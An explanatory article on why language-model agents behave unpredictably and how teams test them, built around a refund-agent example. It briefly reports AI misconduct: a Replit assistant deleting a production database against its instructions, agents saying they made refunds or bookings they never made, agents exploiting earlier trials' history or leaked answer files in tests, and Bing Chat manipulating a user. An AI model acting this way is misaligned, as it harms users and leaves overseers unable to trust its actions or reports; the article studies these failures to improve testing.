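# Testing and releasing language-model agents: why their behaviour is hard to predict, and how repeated testing and release manage the gap

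## How does releasing an agent differ from releasing ordinary software?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. The model is a neural network that a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has trained on a very large amount of text. On its own, it can only take in text and write text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding ordinary code that gives it a list of tools, such as a database search or a payment system, carries out the tool calls it writes, and returns the results so that it can choose its next action. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) describes agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Anthropic uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs the work, and "workflow" for those in which the developer's code fixes the order of the steps.

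Releasing software means letting real users run it, with real money and data. Much of what developers do when they release an agent comes from long practice with other software. An agent differs from that software in where its rules are, as even a very small agent shows.

### One run of a customer-support agent

An online shop might want an agent to look up orders and issue refunds, a use that Anthropic singles out as promising. The developer starts with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions in plain English in every conversation. These include the shop's refund policy, which covers damaged goods up to 30 days after delivery. The agent may refund at most $100 without approval and should pass unusual cases to staff. The developer also writes a short description of each tool. The refund example in Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, has tools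 for verifying the customer's identity, processing the refund and sending a confirmation. This shop adds one for looking up an order.

A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and that she wants her money back. Leaving aside the identity check, the run goes like this:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the model.
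2. The model writes a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names the order-lookup tool and gives the order number. Writing it changes nothing in the shop's systems.
3. The harness recognises the tool call, runs the lookup and adds the result to the text: one kettle, $45, 12 days since delivery.
4. The model receives the longer text and writes another tool call, for a refund of $45.
5. The harness checks the amount against a $100 limit in its own code, instructs the payment system and adds the payment system's reply to the text.
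6. The model writes a message telling the customer that her money is on its way. The message contains no tool call, so the harness ends the loop.

Many developers also have the harness stop a run after a maximum number of steps, in case the model never reaches a final message.

The full record of the run is its trace. Developers distinguish the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the shop's accounts afterwards, because a model can say it has issued a refund without having called the refund tool. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a user that it has booked a flight, and the way to confirm this is to check the database for a reservation.

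### The same policy as an ordinary function

A programmer could put the shop's policy into a few lines of code:

```
def may_refund(item):
    return (item.damaged
            and item.days_since_delivery <= 30
            and item.price <= 100)
```

Anyone who knows the programming language can read the function and see how it will handle a refund request for a kettle on day 31. The function has three conditions, each true or false, so eight tests cover every combination, and a few more check the boundaries at 30 days and $100. It normally gives the same answer for the same item. When a customer complains, an engineer can trace the request line by line, find the condition that stopped the refund, and change it without touching the other two.

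Now suppose the customer writes 34 days after delivery and explains that she was in hospital when the parcel came. The function refuses the refund, but nobody can look up what the agent will do. Its system prompt contains both a 30-day limit and an instruction to pass unusual cases to staff, and how the agent balances them depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. The agent might refuse, pay, or pass the case on, and it may do something different if it gets the same message again. The result might also change if she wrote angrily or in Portuguese, or added that a manager had already agreed to the refund.

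### How far the contrast holds

Many conventional programs have surprised their developers, but people who write about agents tend to compare them with unusually predictable software. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, writes in *Agent Engineering* (2025) that traditional software "assumes you mostly know the inputs and can define the outputs". In *You don’t know what your agent will do until it’s in production*, also published by LangChain, Chase and Crowder (2026) describe traditional software as having users who click buttons and fill in forms, and test suites that might cover 80 to 90% of the paths through the code.

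In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1969) described a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test covers a negligible share of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". Larger programs are also less likely to be correct. If each of *N* components is right with probability *p*, the whole program is right with a probability of roughly *p* to the power *N*, which is about 37% for 1,000 components at 99.9% each. Dijkstra's *On the reliability of programs* describes large projects that end with software that is full of bugs and stays that way.

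The remark does not hold for every function. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne points out that a programmer can test a function completely if it has few possible inputs, as with the eight combinations above. Even a mathematical proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, which may be wrong or incomplete.

Most programs never had a complete specification. According to *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), engineers write formal specifications for a narrow range of work, such as chip design and reactor control, where failure has serious consequences. For text editors, databases and operating systems, they rely on tests of common inputs. Web companies were also releasing software gradually, sending new versions to a small share of users and comparing versions on live traffic, long before language models could call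 tools.

### What is new

Dijkstra's answer to the problem of the multiplier was that programmers have to look inside the mechanism and use its structure to reason from the cases that passed to the cases nobody tried. If they treat it as a black box, he argued, they can only sample its behaviour. Eight tests are enough for the refund function because a programmer can see in the code that a $45 kettle and a $46 kettle take the same path.

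Developers usually cannot trace an agent's decision to its cause. They can read the system prompt, but it is only one input to the decision, and the procedure that produces the decision lies in the model's weights. Stoica and colleagues write that finding the root of a wrong answer is "far from trivial" even with access to all of a model's parameters. Many product teams lack that access. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and found that 17 relied on closed models from outside providers or comparable proprietary sources.

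Stoica and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of a written program. In conventional development, a programmer turns a description of the task into a program, which then handles each input. A language model receives the description and the input together, so if the description has a gap, there is no code to show how the model will fill it. Their example is the question of how long it takes to go from Venice to Paris, which doesn't specify the means of transport or whether Paris is in France or Texas. A gap in a refund policy has more serious consequences. In one failure they list, an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about whether a ticket qualified for a refund, and the airline eventually had to honour it.

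The range of inputs also differs. The multiplier had far too many inputs to test, but every one was a pair of numbers of known length, and a refund form limits the customer to fields that the programmer chose. The support agent accepts anything a person can type. LangChain gives the example of "do what you did last time but differently", which an agent, like a human, could interpret in several ways. Other messages lead to results that the business did not intend. Stoica and colleagues also list a Chevrolet customer-service chatbot that agreed to sell a late-model car for $1. Conventional programs accept free text too, in search boxes and complaint forms, but they seldom pay out money based on it.

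Even after reading the whole trace, two people may disagree about whether a run went well. The refund function is right if it applies its three conditions, but if the agent pays the customer who was in hospital, one manager may see good service and another a breach of policy. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe correctness in agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that several different responses may be equally acceptable, and what is acceptable can depend on context, phrasing and who is asking. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it used a loophole in the policy to find a better solution for the user than the test allowed for.

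Some results are still matters of fact, such as whether $45 left the shop's account or whether a coding agent's program runs. Tone, fairness and the reading of an ambiguous request need a person's judgement, or a grader that substitutes for it. The need for judgement also makes it harder to know when to stop testing. For ordinary code, a team can at least measure what share of the statements or branches its tests run. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for agents, and teams use their own rules instead.

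### The cycle of build, test, release, observe, refine and repeat

LangChain proposed in December 2025 that teams treat release as a step within development, in a cycle it calls "build, test, ship, observe, refine, repeat". The shop's team would build the agent by choosing a model, writing the system prompt and defining the tools. It would then test the situations it can imagine, such as damaged goods, late returns and an order number that does not exist. After release, it would read the traces and find the message about the hospital, a situation nobody had thought of, which the agent had met with a flat refusal. The team might then add a sentence about illness to the system prompt, add the case to its regression suite (the tests that check whether a later change has broken anything), and release again.

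LangChain describes the change as a move from "test exhaustively, then ship" to "test reasonably, ship to learn what actually matters". The argument is that a team cannot foresee everything customers will write, so past some point it learns more from real messages than from inventing more test messages.

LangChain also earns money from this cycle. It sells LangSmith, a platform the essay recommends at the end. LangChain's *What is LangSmith?* presents the platform as covering the build, test, deploy and monitor stages. The essay's evidence is LangChain's own experience of watching what it says were thousands of teams over three years. The essay names successes, including Clay, LinkedIn and Cloudflare, but gives no figures comparing teams that followed the cycle with teams that did not.

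Guidance from Anthropic and Microsoft places a similar emphasis to LangChain's on building, evaluating and improving, according to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers. The survey also describes how users of Anthropic's own research agent complained that the agent missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether poor search queries, bad choices of source or failing tools were to blame until it began recording traces in production. Updating the agent was also difficult because runs lasted so long that a new version could arrive partway through them, so Anthropic kept the old version running beside the new one and moved traffic across gradually.

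How much testing is "reasonable" remains open. Anthropic warns that teams without tests catch problems only in production, where repairing one failure creates others. In *The Agent Development Lifecycle*, LangChain co-founder Chase (2026) puts more weight on testing before release than the 2025 essay did, writing that the best organisations "ship early, but they do not ship blindly". A mistaken $45 refund costs little and a team can learn from it, but some agents can do harm that no later revision repairs.

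Many teams rely heavily on what they learn after release. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 15 had no curated set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of more than 1,300 professionals, similarly found that more respondents had some means of observing their agents (nearly 89%) than ran evaluations (52%).

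These teams also gave their agents little freedom. Sixteen of the 20 used structured workflows, so many of their systems were hardly agents by Anthropic's definition. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks and caution against treating such figures as fixed rates. Still, any team can choose to limit its agent this way. The shop could keep the 30-day rule and the $100 limit in code, where anyone can read them, and use the model only to understand the complaint and fill in the facts. It would then have less to find out after release, and it would give the customer who had been in hospital the same refusal every time.

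## Why can an agent's behaviour not be worked out in advance?

If the shop lets the model weigh its 30-day limit against a customer's stay in hospital, nobody can look up the decision beforehand. The difficulty comes partly from the model, partly from the computers that run it, and partly from the agent acting in surroundings that change. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

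### The decision rule is spread across the weights

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes one step of the calculation. The model computes a long list of numbers for each token in the text so far. It then scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token by combining the list at the final position with a learned list for that token. The software uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

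Anyone who holds the weights can carry out this calculation exactly, but nobody can point to the part that deals with a customer who was in hospital. The model turns the system prompt's sentence about 30 days into numbers and mixes them with the numbers for every other sentence. The choice between paying and refusing comes out of billions of multiplications, none of which corresponds to a rule. In practice, the way to find out what a model does with a message is to give it the message. There are far too many possible messages to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible texts of only 20 tokens.

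An agent can also break a rule in its system prompt, because the rule is not enforced the way code is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this.

Researchers have made some progress at reading weights. The software developer Simon Willison describes work from 2026 in which leading models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, took another model's raw weights as text, then interpreted and modified them. He repeated one of the examples with a smaller model on his laptop. But a model whose weights fit into a readable text is far smaller than those behind commercial agents, and no one has yet turned a large model's weights into rules that a programmer could check as easily as the refund function.

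### Identical runs can differ

Most software that runs language models converts the tokens' scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them, rather than always taking the token with the highest score. If token *i* has score *sᵢ*, its probability is exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*sⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*. The number *T*, called the temperature, controls how random the draw is.

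Suppose the support agent's model is about to write the name of a tool. It gives "refund" a score of 2.0, "escalate" 1.5, and every other token a much lower score. At a temperature of 1, it writes "refund" about 62% of the time. This rises to 73% at a temperature of 0.5 and to more than 99% at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the software doesn't choose randomly and always takes the token with the highest score.

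A different token may only change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but an agent's harness turns the text into an action, so one token can decide whether a shop pays a customer or sends her to a member of staff.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run with a fixed seed repeats exactly if the weights, text, settings and numerical details of the computation also stay the same. Customers of a commercial model do not control all of these. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs still diverged across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service, though rarely and at a small number of token positions.

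A model's output can still vary at temperature zero because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. If the machine added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101.

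A model's score for each token is a sum of a great many products. Companies that run models process several customers' requests together in a batch to make better use of their chips, and the software chooses an order of addition that suits the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their requests can change the last digits of the scores. This usually has no effect, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that it can swap two tokens that are almost tied for first place. Two runs that began with the same prompt then continue from different texts.

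In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested whether varying batch sizes cause a model's outputs to differ. It ran the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). Willison (2025) quotes the lab's argument that batch size is the main cause. The lab argued that the more common explanation, the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, is not the main cause because a typical pass through a model seldom contains an operation where that order would matter. The lab then rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 outputs were identical. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, because the variation vanished when the lab removed its supposed cause.

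*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the fix initially caused a slowdown of about 61.5%, which the team behind SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced to about 34%.

These differences can be large enough to change test scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites measurements by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Huo and colleagues compare the result to a flaky test, one that passes and then fails although nobody has changed the program. When an agent fails such a test, its developers may not know whether a defect or chance caused the failure.

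Repeatable runs would help them find out, but repeatability is a much weaker property than predictability. If the shop removed every source of randomness, the customer's message about the hospital would get the same reply on Monday and on Tuesday. The shop would still have to try the message once to learn that reply, and it still wouldn't know how the agent would reply to a customer who had been abroad instead, or who wrote after 36 days instead of 34.

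### Rewording a request can change the result

On an online form, a customer who wants to "cancel my subscription" and one who wants to "end my plan" click the same button. If they type those words to a language model instead, it receives different tokens and computes different scores from the first step on. Training teaches models to treat most paraphrases alike, but nothing in the calculation guarantees it, so testing is needed to find out how well they do.

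Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, paraphrase each test task five times the way hurried users write, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. For example, it rewrote a formal question about the population of a capital city to end in "latest census pls". The researchers divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording and capped the result at 1.

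On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and work with files, the scores for robustness to rewording in Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* run from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability scored 0.77, meaning it answered correctly only about three quarters as often when the wording changed. On tau-bench, where agents serve simulated airline customers with a fixed set of tools, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading can lead to few different actions when only a handful of tool calls are possible, while on the open web it can start a completely different search on which later steps then build.

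Some of the loss may come from flawed paraphrases. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep all the information, but the filter they describe only cleaned up formatting and removed versions shorter than ten characters, so a paraphrase that dropped a detail could have passed.

### Errors over many steps

If each step of a run has a 99% chance of succeeding, and the run succeeds only if every step does, then a 50-step run has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of succeeding. This is Dijkstra's formula for a program made of many components, with steps in place of components. Huo and colleagues note that agents fixing problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps. To complete 99% of its 50-step runs, an agent would need to get about 99.98% of its steps right.

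The formula is useful as a warning, but it gives poor forecasts because it is correct only if each step has the same chance of failing, whatever happened before, and the agent never recovers from an error.

Agents can correct some of their own errors. For example, a model that enters the wrong order number can try again when the lookup tool returns "not found". If an agent makes errors at 1% of steps and repairs half of them, lasting errors fall to 0.5% per step, and the chance of finishing 50 steps without one rises to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. How much repair helps depends on whether errors leave a sign that the agent can detect. A refund to the wrong customer may leave none, because the payment system returns the same confirmation as it would for the right customer.

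Steps are not independent either, since failures tend to cluster in difficult tasks. In an extreme case, an agent could get every step right in 99 tasks out of 100 and every step wrong in the other one. Its average would also be 99% per step, but it would complete 99% of its tasks instead of the 61% given by the formula.

In other cases, the same kind of dependence means that multiplying failure rates underestimates the risk. The shop might add a second agent to check refunds and calculate that if each agent misses 1% of the mistakes, both will miss only one in 10,000. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which makes such a calculation invalid.

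An early mistake can also cause later ones. Huo and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands its instruction in the first step and builds the wrong thing, and nobody notices until the agent is stuck in an endless loop. Under the formula, this is one failed run like any other, even though dozens of wrong steps may have changed files or accounts. A team therefore has to run 50-step tasks to learn how often its agent completes them and what state it leaves files and accounts in when it fails.

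### The agent changes what it will see next

Hydari and Iqbal point out that what an agent reads at each step depends on its last action and on the state of its environment at that moment.

In one example, a support agent asks the customer a clarifying question in one run, checks her account first in another, and recommends passing her to a person in a third. After this single difference, the runs receive different inputs. If the agent asks a question, the customer answers it, perhaps with a detail that changes the case, whereas she may stop writing if she hears that a colleague will call her.

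Every input to Dijkstra's multiplier was a pair of numbers that a tester could write down beforehand. When testing an agent, the team can fix the opening message and the starting contents of the database, but later messages depend on what the agent has done and how a person has reacted to it. The agent also changes the database as it works. Once a run has refunded the kettle, the next run will find the order already refunded unless the team resets the database.

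Small differences can grow over a long exchange. Rabanser and colleagues discuss Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft released in preview in 2023. In long conversations its manner drifted until it professed feelings for users or became hostile, and in one widely published transcript it tried to convince a man to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. Tests only a few exchanges long would probably have missed the problem.

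### The parts change under a finished product

Even if the shop's team tests its agent thoroughly and then changes nothing, the agent's behaviour may change. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that a provider may put a different model behind the same name without telling its customers. Switching to another provider of nominally the same open model may also change the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* links such differences to how providers format prompts and compress the weights, among other causes.

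The tools and data an agent uses also change. A supplier can rename a field in a tool's output or switch from a 24-hour clock to a 12-hour one. A conventional program that looks for the old field name will usually stop with an error. A language model will carry on, usually interpreting the new output correctly but sometimes misreading it without raising an error.

Pan, Hong and Xie describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed. They argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration a team tested, and that the affected parts need retesting after a change to the model, prompt, tools or policy.

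### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured several of these effects together. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, at three levels of difficulty, each with a single correct answer. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, leaving out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them. In these tasks, the agent follows a written policy to change bookings and issue refunds, and passes if the database ends up as it should.

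Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before answering, have no such setting, so they ran with their normal randomness. The researchers then tried the paraphrases, simulated faults, such as timeouts, in 20% of calls, and changed the format of dates, field names and replies. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the traces for violations such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

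Outcome consistency is the most direct measure of run-to-run variation. For each task, let *p* be the share of the five runs that succeeded. The task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score depends only on whether the runs agree. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore get very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40 scores 1, while an agent that solves every task three times out of five scores 0.04.

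A mistake in this formula in the first version of the paper gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction, made after four readers reported the mistake. The researchers also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions in a file in their working directory and on websites that host copies of the test, and blocked both routes.

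The corrected scores for the oldest model and one of the newest show where agents have improved. The scores come from the GAIA page and the tracker's pages *Agent: GPT-5.5* and *Claude 3 Haiku*. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency here also covers how similar the agent's actions and costs were from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because averaging could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

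| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), GAIA | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, tau-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, tau-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

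On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.60. Claude 3 Haiku, a model two years older, scored 0.84, largely because it failed so many tasks every time. Across all 15 models, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the larger models having more ways to solve a task. Some of the variation on GAIA may also come from the live web pages the agents read.

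Predictability accounts for most of the improvement in the table. It reflects whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Newer models are better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. They have improved less at predicting which individual tasks they will fail. On tau-bench, setting aside the tasks with the lowest stated confidence helped most models no more than setting aside tasks at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions. The shop could not rely on most of these agents to flag the refunds a person should check.

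Most models scored close to 1 for handling faults and changed formats. But the fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the agent would see an error on only about 2% of calls.

Safety clearly improved on tau-bench, where the newest models broke far fewer rules. But wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is a particular concern for a refund agent.

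Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has risen much less than accuracy. Part of the gap comes from the reliability scale, on which a model that fails almost every task already scores about 0.7. A fairer comparison measures each gain as a share of the distance left to a perfect score. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA rose by 57% of that distance and reliability by about a third. On tau-bench the figures are 74% and 63%, a smaller gap. According to Princeton's tracker, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

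The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a different harness might have produced different results. There are only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points. The safety scores depend on the judgement of another language model. The researchers add that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

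### Would a more capable model solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from accuracy as models improve, because current models are far from perfect accuracy and researchers keep devising harder tests. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would not need the separate measurement, since it would be perfectly consistent and would be right to be fully confident every time.

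The objection is reasonable even when accuracy is below 100%. By the consistency formula, an agent with average accuracy *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. For routine work that an agent almost always gets right, such as a $45 refund for a cracked kettle, consistency largely follows from capability. But high accuracy on one set of messages does not show how the agent handles other wordings, or how much damage its remaining failures do.

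Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on harder work, a set of 122 long professional tasks, and includes models newer than any in the Princeton study. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, followed by models including Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. These pass rates don't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. If it does, a team can identify those tasks and give them to people, but the team can't do that if the agent fails different tasks on each run.

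## How do you write a test for an agent's behaviour?

The decision to pay or refuse a refund comes from the model, but ordinary code carries it out. If the refund tool pays the wrong order, a test of the agent's judgement will fail even if the agent's decision was correct. It makes sense to test the code first, with the same methods as for any other program.

### The code around the model

The harness acts on whatever the model writes, so a developer who wants to test the harness has to control what the model writes. The usual way is to replace the model with a small program that returns fixed replies, which programmers call a mock. A test that the shop's harness enforces its $100 limit could look like this:

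```
def test_refund_over_limit_is_blocked():
    shop = test_shop(order="4417", price=145)
    model = FixedReplies([
        tool_call("refund", order="4417", amount=145),
        message("I have passed this to a colleague."),
    ])
    run_agent(model, shop)
    assert shop.refunds == []
```

The last line makes the test fail if any money has left the shop. A real model with clear instructions might attempt a $145 refund once in a thousand runs or never, so a developer could wait a long time to see how the harness handles it. With fixed replies, the attempt happens in every run, within a fraction of a second and without model fees. The developer can also script other awkward replies, such as an amount written as "forty-five dollars", a call to a tool that does not exist, or a refund for somebody else's order.

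*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at BMW and Amazon Web Services test agents in layers. They first test each tool by itself, checking, for example, that a search for events in Munich returns events. They then use a mocked model to check that the parts work together. Finally, they run the whole agent with a real model, which is slower and costs money. A failure at one layer stops the process, so a broken date parser holds up a release before anyone pays for a model call.

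A mock can also bring a conversation to the point that a developer wants to test. In BMW's prototype of an assistant for drivers, the mock supplies fixed replies to greet the driver and report that the car is in order. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres, and the test checks that the model looks up free appointments and books one for the tyres.

Kohl and colleagues warn that if every part is a mock, the test shows nothing about how the real parts work together. They report faster diagnosis of failures in their own projects, but they did not compare development with and without such tests.

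### Coverage and mutation score

Coverage helps a team judge how well it has tested ordinary code. It is the share of lines, or of branches (the possible outcomes of each condition), that run during the tests. Coverage shows which code the tests never reach, but a line can run without any test checking its result.

For example, the shop's refund function has three conditions. A single test with a damaged $45 kettle, 12 days after delivery, runs the whole function, so line coverage is 100%. But the test would also pass if a programmer had typed "less than 30 days" instead of "at most 30 days".

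The mutation score measures whether tests notice such faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The score is the share of faulty copies on which at least one test fails. Suppose the tool makes four copies of the refund function:

| Deliberate fault | Result of the kettle test |
|---|---|
| "At most 30 days" becomes "more than 30 days" | Fails, so it catches the fault |
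| "At most $100" becomes "more than $100" | Fails, so it catches the fault |
| "At most 30 days" becomes "less than 30 days" | Passes |
| The first "and" becomes "or" | Passes |

The mutation score is 50%. A test on exactly day 30 would catch the third fault, and a test with an undamaged kettle would catch the fourth. In larger programs a perfect score may be impossible, because some changes make no difference to what the program does.

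*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to ten open-source agents, each with at least 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study looked in particular at harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and decides whether to run it. On average, the developers' own tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and caught 34% of the deliberate faults.

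The averages cover a wide range of results. The tests for RD-Agent, an agent for data research, caught under 4% of the faults, while those for the coding agent Kimi Code caught 71%. Kimi Code's tests ran 93% of the lines that depend on model output, so many of the faults they missed were in code they had run.

Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 conditions in this code by hand. The tests never ran half of them, and tried every outcome of only about a quarter. Coverage was best for code that handles tool calls, which have a fixed format. It was much lower for error-recovery code, where tests tried every outcome of 18% of the conditions. This code runs only after something has gone wrong, so a developer has to recreate the failure to test it.

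Kimi Code's developers have a set of reusable stand-ins that produce valid model replies and sequences of tool calls, and Xiong and colleagues think these explain much of Kimi Code's lead. Comparing individual projects gives only weak evidence for this explanation, but an experiment also supports it. The researchers built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write tests, and gave it guidance on what valid replies and states look like. Without the guidance, its gains in line coverage were about half as large.

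HarnessTester found 122 bugs in recent versions of these agents, 88 of them new, and developers confirmed 69. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates websites. Its harness replaces passwords and other secrets with a placeholder before saving a record of the run, but it missed secrets stored in a list inside another list. This bug was in the harness, so a better model would not have prevented the leak. HarnessTester caught only 43 of 250 older bugs that developers had already fixed, even though it was told which functions to test. The best general-purpose test generators caught two.

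### A test for the cracked kettle

Full coverage of the harness would still leave open whether the agent pays the customer with the cracked kettle. For that, the team needs a behavioural test, which runs the agent with its real model in a situation that the team has prepared. Written out, the task might look like this:

```
today: 15 May 2026
database: order 4417, one kettle, $45,
          delivered 3 May, not refunded
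customer: Your kettle arrived with a cracked lid.
          You want your money back, not a new kettle.
          Give your order number if the agent asks.
pass if:
  - there is exactly one refund: $45 for order 4417
  - nothing else in the shop's accounts has changed
  - the identity check came before the refund
  - the last message explains the refund clearly
trials: 5
```

The starting database contains everything the agent will look up. The test also needs a fixed date, because with the real date the kettle would pass the 30-day limit in June and a correct agent would start failing. Princeton removed several tau-bench airline tasks because they referred to past dates that made the requested action impossible.

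A second language model usually plays the customer, since nobody can write the customer's replies before knowing what the agent will ask. The model's instructions describe what the customer wants and knows. The team has to check this model too, because if it invents an order number, the agent may fail the task without making a mistake.

The criteria should include only what the agent could know. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A task might require a script without specifying where to save it, while the test checks one particular location. To guard against this, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known correct result that passes every grader. For the kettle, a developer could make the right tool calls by hand and confirm that the test passes.

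The team runs several trials because a single pass or failure may be luck. Each trial starts from a fresh copy of the database and files, so that earlier trials can't affect it. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

### Grading the result

The refund in the database is the most important of the four criteria, because the agent may say it made a refund when it didn't. The same applies to agents that use websites. According to Anthropic, WebArena, a benchmark for such agents, checks the site's own records for an order, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order was recorded.

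*τ-Bench* compares the whole database with the state it should be in, which also catches actions nobody asked for, such as a second refund. This check misses harm that leaves the database unchanged, such as giving one customer another's address, so a test for that has to examine the agent's messages.

Anthropic found that tests requiring the exact sequence of tool calls from a successful run were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the tester had not thought of. For example, one agent may look up the kettle order by its number and another by the customer's name, and both can issue the correct refund.

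The identity check is different, because checking who the customer is after paying her defeats the purpose. The test should therefore require the check to come first. Kohl and colleagues go further with an agent that helps engineers find the cause of cloud failures. They test that it reads the system's architecture before the error logs, because similar errors can come from many services and the logs alone often suggest the wrong cause. That order is reasonable, but an agent that found the right cause another way would fail the test, so it would be fairer to check the diagnosis.

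Checks on individual steps are most useful for calls that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated steps that change the environment from steps that only read it, in runs of tau-bench and a coding benchmark. Each additional wrong step that changed something cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an 80% chance of success to about 24%. Part of this effect comes from how tau-bench grades runs, since a wrong change usually leaves the database in the wrong state. Outside the benchmark, a mistaken refund also harms a shop more than a mistaken lookup, because the shop loses money.

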